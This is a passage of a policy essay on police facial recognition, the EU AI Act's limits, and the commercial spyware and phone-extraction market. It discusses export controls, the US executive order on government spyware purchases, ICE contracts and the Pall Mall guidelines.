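Police in democracies argue that facial recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, and officers are supposed to check each alert before they act. These results are much better than those of the force's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who evaluated those trials in 2019, could verify only eight of 42 matches.

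Critics can no longer rely on the claim that the technology does not work. But the arrest figure does not show how many suspects police would have caught anyway, and police made roughly one arrest per 3,000 scans. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias reliably.

Police also have an incentive to accept more errors. When British police forces learned that the software for searching their national database was biased, they raised its threshold for a match to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about losing leads, and police leaders reversed the change, as the Guardian reported in December 2025.

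As with the monitoring of posts, greater accuracy does not resolve the concern about protest, because better software can identify everyone at a demonstration more reliably. London's results are good evidence for using facial recognition to search a crowd for a short list of serious suspects, but they provide little evidence about whether a government will keep to such a list.

### What the EU prohibited

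While European legislators were negotiating the AI Act in 2023, Funk and colleagues used the edition to urge them to prohibit AI in facial recognition, "predictive policing" and real-time biometric identification. The Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, are much narrower.

| Sought in 2023 | What the Act does |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time biometric identification | Bans police use in public places, with exceptions |
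| Ban on facial recognition | Bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, but allows most other uses under conditions |
| Ban on predictive policing | Bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |

Police may still use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security or defence.

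The Act does not ban searches of recorded footage but classes them as high-risk. It requires police to link them to a specific offence and, in most cases, obtain approval within 48 hours. These duties have not taken effect. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

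Under these rules, police in an EU country could not search live metro cameras for someone like Glukhin, because an unannounced one-man demonstration is not a listed crime. They might still identify him from recordings. In March 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition on people who attend banned assemblies, including Pride marches. Whether the EU's ban covers this depends partly on whether officers run the search during the march or afterwards.

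## Commercial spyware and the proposed limits on selling and buying surveillance tools

Cameras can show police who attended a protest, but to read those people's private messages, police usually need access to a phone. They can get it remotely with commercial spyware, or they can use a data-extraction tool to copy the contents of a device they physically hold. Funk and her co-authors discuss both tools alongside AI surveillance because all three are sold in the same market, to many of the same buyers. Neither spyware nor data extraction depends on machine learning, so the EU's AI Act does little to restrict them.

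### How the tools get into a phone

Spyware exploits security flaws in a phone's software. Cheaper products usually need the target to click on a link or open a file. The most expensive ones can infect a phone through a message sent in an ordinary app, without the target clicking on anything (Feldstein and Kot, 2023, *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*). The operator can then copy files and read even encrypted messages, because the spyware can access them on the phone before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted.

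Police connect an extraction tool to a phone they have seized. Some tools get around the limit on password guesses and try combinations until one works. Others copy the storage bit by bit, which can recover deleted files because they often leave traces in free space. Police cannot use these tools on the phone of an exile abroad, but once they have a phone, extraction reveals about as much as spyware.

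*The Global Drive to Control Big Tech* (Shahbaz and Funk, 2021) describes two separate spyware campaigns against the Indian activist Anand Teltumbde, which the rights group Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, uncovered. Police arrested him in April 2020, and the case against him reportedly relied heavily on information from his electronic devices. Shahbaz and Funk do not claim that spyware supplied that information. But spyware can also alter evidence, and a US forensics firm later reported that hackers had planted files on the computer of one of his co-defendants.

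### 45, 74 or 100 countries

In the same edition, Shahbaz and Funk reported that researchers suspected authorities in at least 45 of 70 countries of having spyware or data-extraction tools from private firms. Two years later, in the Lawfare article *Biden’s Spyware Order*, Steven Feldstein and Funk (2023) wrote that at least 74 governments had acquired such tools, and that at least 56 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it.

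Both numbers come from the global inventory that Feldstein and Kot published a month earlier, which covers contracts for spyware and extraction tools from 2011 to 2023. The Lawfare article says that the 56 governments bought "spyware", but one of the Israeli firms named in the inventory, Cellebrite, is best known for extraction. Fewer than 56 governments therefore probably bought Israeli spyware in the strict sense.

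Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has given higher estimates, putting the number of countries that had bought commercial intrusion software at more than 80 in 2023 and about 100 in April 2026, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026). The newer figure became public through news reports of a conference in Glasgow, without a list of countries that outsiders could check. The reports also differ on what it measures. SOFX says the countries have "procured" the software, while UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*, relaying a Politico article, says they "have" it, which could include countries that built their own.

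| Figure | Who counted | What counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 70 | Shahbaz and Funk | Suspected access to spyware or extraction tools | 2021 edition |
| 65 | Feldstein | Contracts with spyware vendors | Published in 2020 |
| 74 | Feldstein and Kot | Contracts for spyware or extraction tools | 2011–2023 |
| More than 80 | NCSC | Purchases of intrusion software | Decade to 2023 |
| About 100 | NCSC, in news reports | Intrusion software | Reported in April 2026 |

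The number of buyers may well have risen, but the figures in the table are not enough to establish steady growth or how fast it happened. Shahbaz and Funk's 45 is 64 percent of the countries they covered, while Feldstein and Kot's 74 is about 38 percent of the world's states. The 74 is also a cumulative count, which can never fall, and it still includes customers of FinFisher, a German firm that had shut down by March 2022. Feldstein and Kot changed how they organised the inventory after their earlier count of 65, and they say that closer scrutiny of the industry had revealed more purchases.

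The inventory is more useful for showing which governments have bought the tools. It lists 44 autocracies and 30 democracies. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted roughly equal numbers of each worldwide in 2022, so about half of autocracies and a third of democracies had bought the tools.

### Export controls

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a product abroad. In October 2021, the US Commerce Department announced an export control on intrusion software that, among other things, requires a licence for sales to China and Russia. The rule brought the United States into line with the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member governments coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. However, the rule covers only exports from the United States, and Israel, the leading exporter in Feldstein and Kot's inventory, is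 not a Wassenaar member.

The Entity List lets Washington pressure foreign firms too. American companies need a licence to supply a listed organisation, so a listed spyware firm can lose access to products such as Windows or iPhones. In November 2021 the Commerce Department listed four firms, including Israel's NSO Group, which makes the spyware Pegasus. The listing does not ban NSO from selling Pegasus, but Feldstein and Kot say it nearly bankrupted the company. Feldstein and Funk called the move devastating for the four firms but thought it left most of the industry unscathed. Three months after their article, the department added companies in the Intellexa and Cytrox group, which makes the rival spyware Predator.

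American investors bought NSO in 2025, and the company was still seeking removal from the list in early 2026. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that someone used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement.

Israel could do much more, because its defence ministry must license every sale. The ministry has refused some, but mainly for strategic reasons rather than human rights concerns. Feldstein and Funk cite a report that officials blocked spyware sales to Bangladesh because they feared the technology might reach Pakistan. Israel also kept Pegasus from Ukraine, reportedly to avoid provoking Russia. After the American listings, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports from 102 to 37. The ministry still decides in private, so outsiders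 cannot tell whether it now gives human rights any more weight.

Bangladesh also shows how firms get around a refusal. According to a 2023 report in Haaretz that Feldstein and Kot cite, a company controlled by the Israeli businessman Tal Dilian used a subsidiary in Cyprus to sell phone-interception equipment to the Bangladeshi agency that monitors communications. Dilian later moved the subsidiary to Greece. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, said that several companies moved their export departments to Europe each time Israel tightened its rules.

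Other firms stay where they are and change their names. Italy's Hacking Team became Memento Labs after a leak exposed its customers. Feldstein and Kot wrote in 2023 that it had acquired few new clients, but in 2025 the security company Kaspersky found a Memento product in the toolkit of hackers who had targeted Russia and Belarus. Western licensing does not cover some suppliers, including Chinese exporters such as Semptian. Licensing cannot stop the spread of free code either. Meta found that a hacking group in Pakistan had adapted a spyware program from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

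Controls can still be worth having even if some sales evade them. FinFisher closed after German authorities raided it in an investigation into unlicensed exports. EU states approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology between 2015 and 2017 and rejected only 14, but in 2019 they granted 44 licences for listed items and denied 81. Feldstein and Kot also point out that second-tier spyware is much less capable. If regulation forced Egypt or the United Arab Emirates to settle for it, fewer people would face attacks that work without the target clicking anything, even though the number of countries with spyware would stay the same.

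Feldstein and Funk proposed that more governments adopt compatible export rules, so that firms would have fewer places to go. The Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States launched with partners in 2021, was a step in that direction. Its code of conduct sets out how governments should weigh human rights when they consider a licence, but it is voluntary. A firm that loses a licence in one country can still look for a government that never signed or does not apply the code.

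### Limits on government purchases

A government can also refuse to be a customer. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 bars federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the US government, or a significant risk that foreign actors will use it improperly. Feldstein and Funk mention one likely reason for the order: commercial spyware had reached the devices of at least 50 US government employees in 10 countries. They describe a procedure with three steps:

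1. The agency assesses the product against the order's conditions.
2. It checks that the vendor is not on a classified list of prohibited firms, which the director of national intelligence updates twice a year.
3. It asks the White House for approval.

The conditions cover the seller's other customers as well as the product. Warning signs include a foreign actor using the spyware to intimidate activists or suppress dissent, according to the White House's *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Prohibit U.S. Government Use of Commercial* (2023). Selling to a government that systematically jails or tortures its opponents also counts, even without proof that the government has misused the spyware. The order thus gives firms a reason to drop abusive clients, since firms that keep them could lose their American business.

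Feldstein and Funk saw several gaps in the order. It does not cover tools that governments build themselves, and it allows a waiver in "extraordinary circumstances". It does not bind state and local police, although NSO had demonstrated its products to departments in New York, Los Angeles and San Diego. A later president could also revoke it, so they wanted Congress to put its provisions into law.

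President Trump does not appear to have revoked the order, but the public can learn little about whether agencies follow it, as a contract with the immigration agency ICE has shown. In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, the Israeli-founded maker of a spyware tool called Graphite. A week after the press revealed the deal, the government paused it to check that it complied with the order, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. ICE lifted the pause on August 30, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *ICE to Gain Access to Spyware After Biden Order Dropped* (2025) describes the end of the pause on this one contract, though its headline could suggest that Trump had scrapped the executive order. ICE has since told members of Congress that it has used Paragon's spyware in drug trafficking cases.

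Critics suspect that ICE evaded the rules. EFF called the contract an "end run around the executive order", which it describes as a ban on spyware under foreign control. A US investment firm now owns Paragon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*, but the White House said that the order covers domestic suppliers too. The conduct of Paragon's other customers raises a harder question. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Paragon later ended its contracts in Italy, where some of the targets lived. The order recognises cancelling contracts as a way for a vendor to reduce the risk.

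ICE may therefore have followed the procedure, but it has not published an assessment showing this. Feldstein and Funk had said an agency would have a minimal chance of satisfying the order. ICE resumed its contract in less than 11 months. In July 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee was still asking for the agency's reasons, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. The Knight First Amendment Institute wants Congress to limit when agencies may use such tools, which is close to what Feldstein and Funk had recommended.

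The order also leaves out extraction tools, because it covers only products that access devices remotely. In September 2026 The Daily Beast's *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Technology* reported that ICE had set aside $96 million over five years for Cellebrite's systems, up from $35.5 million under a 2019 deal. The $96 million is 48 times the value of the Paragon contract. Feldstein and Funk had already warned that more than 2,000 state and local police agencies had bought Cellebrite tools with little oversight. Many Americans are far more likely to encounter this technology than Graphite, since police use extraction even in shoplifting and graffiti cases.

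The US government has also loosened its financial sanctions. In March 2024 the Treasury Department froze the US assets of Dilian and an associate, along with those of five companies in the Intellexa group, and barred Americans from doing business with them. It sanctioned more people that September. In December 2025 it removed three people from the sanctions list, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa, but left Dilian on it.

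Other governments have made non-binding promises of restraint. In 2023 the United States and 10 other countries pledged to limit their own use of spyware. In 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process, a series of international talks on commercial hacking tools. The talks produced a voluntary code for states in April 2025, which more than 27 countries have supported. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the code does not ban buying high-risk spyware.

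### Company due diligence

In the 2023 edition, Funk and her co-authors called for firms that export surveillance technology to report publicly each year on their human rights due diligence, meaning their checks before and after a sale on whether a product could be used to abuse rights. The reports would explain what a firm examines before a sale, what it requires of resellers, how it handles suspicious requests and which countries it sells to. The list of countries would probably be the most useful part, because researchers now have to piece it together from leaks and infected phones. A firm that had to publish it would also find it harder to deflect scrutiny with a general promise.

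Cellebrite's record shows why a vendor's promise to respect human rights is not enough. The company claimed to "prioritize a human rights-based approach", but Feldstein and Kot found sources indicating sales to at least 23 governments, including those of Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and China. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite tools to unlock the phones of journalists and activists and then installed spyware on them. Cellebrite cut off the customers concerned two months later, but only after outsiders had discovered the abuse. The Pegasus attack on Đokić in 2026 suggests that Serbian activists still had reason to fear other vendors' products.

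No law in the United States or the EU appears to require the full report that Funk and her co-authors described. EU export law requires the European Commission to publish yearly data on licence applications for surveillance technology, including their destinations, but governments supply the data, which do not show how each firm vets its customers. The EU's general law on corporate due diligence applies only to very large companies and does not cover the distribution of export-controlled goods once a state has licensed the export. Some firms publish reports voluntarily. In its first report, in 2021, NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries but did not name them.

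In November 2026, 14 governments in the Pall Mall Process adopted guidelines for the industry. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, monitor and report abuse, and halt sales when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Companies should also "consider" remedies for victims. The guidelines are non-binding and carry no penalties, so any pressure has to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export. The United States backed the guidelines. Human rights groups said they fall short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

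Resellers make even good-faith checks on buyers difficult. A manufacturer may know only the broker it sold to, and the broker may know little about the agency that will use the product. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls the opacity of these middlemen a gap in current policy. Funk and her co-authors had asked for disclosure on this point.

Vendors may struggle to monitor how their spyware is used after a sale. NSO has long denied having any access to its customers' operations. If that is true, it has to learn about abuse from the customers themselves or from outsiders. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that Tusk alleged in December 2026 that NSO had access to what Polish officials collected with Pegasus. Such access would help a firm spot misuse, but it would also let a foreign company see a government's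 secrets. The American order treats a vendor's unauthorised use of such data as a security risk. Tamper-proof logs that only an independent auditor could open might address both concerns, though governments would have to accept the audit.

### Lawful use and the call for a moratorium

Police have a good argument for keeping some of these tools. Criminals also use encryption, which has made many ordinary wiretaps useless. Hacking one suspect's phone under a warrant is less dangerous to everyone else than forcing companies to weaken encryption for all their users. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2024) recognises a need for "legitimate and responsible" use, and the French foreign ministry says such tools have helped fight organised crime.

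Feldstein and Kot accept spyware only if the case involves a specific serious crime or a grave threat to national security, less intrusive methods have failed or would be futile, and officers may take only relevant data for a limited time. The last condition is hard to meet with software that gives access to the whole phone. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights, found it "virtually unimaginable" that Pegasus could satisfy European human rights law. Even when a warrant limits what officers may keep, somebody has to check what they took. In Poland, prosecutors investigating past surveillance have charged nine people, but only after a change of government.

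The UN human rights office and many campaigners have called for a moratorium on commercial spyware, which would halt sales or use until safeguards exist. In 2022 Costa Rica became the first country to support a global moratorium. Feldstein and Funk reported these calls without joining them, and their own proposals would leave a regulated market in place. A moratorium is simpler to enforce than a licensing system because officials don't have to judge each customer. It would also put the burden of proof on the industry, which has had more than a decade to show that it can prevent abuse. But police would lose lawful uses of spyware too, and states that can build their own tools would still have them.

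A moratorium also binds only the governments that adopt it. Catalonia's regional government approved one in April 2023, after researchers found that Pegasus or similar spyware had targeted or infected more than 65 people, many of them Catalan politicians and activists. Feldstein and Kot think Spain's national government was probably responsible, but a regional moratorium cannot stop that government from buying spyware.
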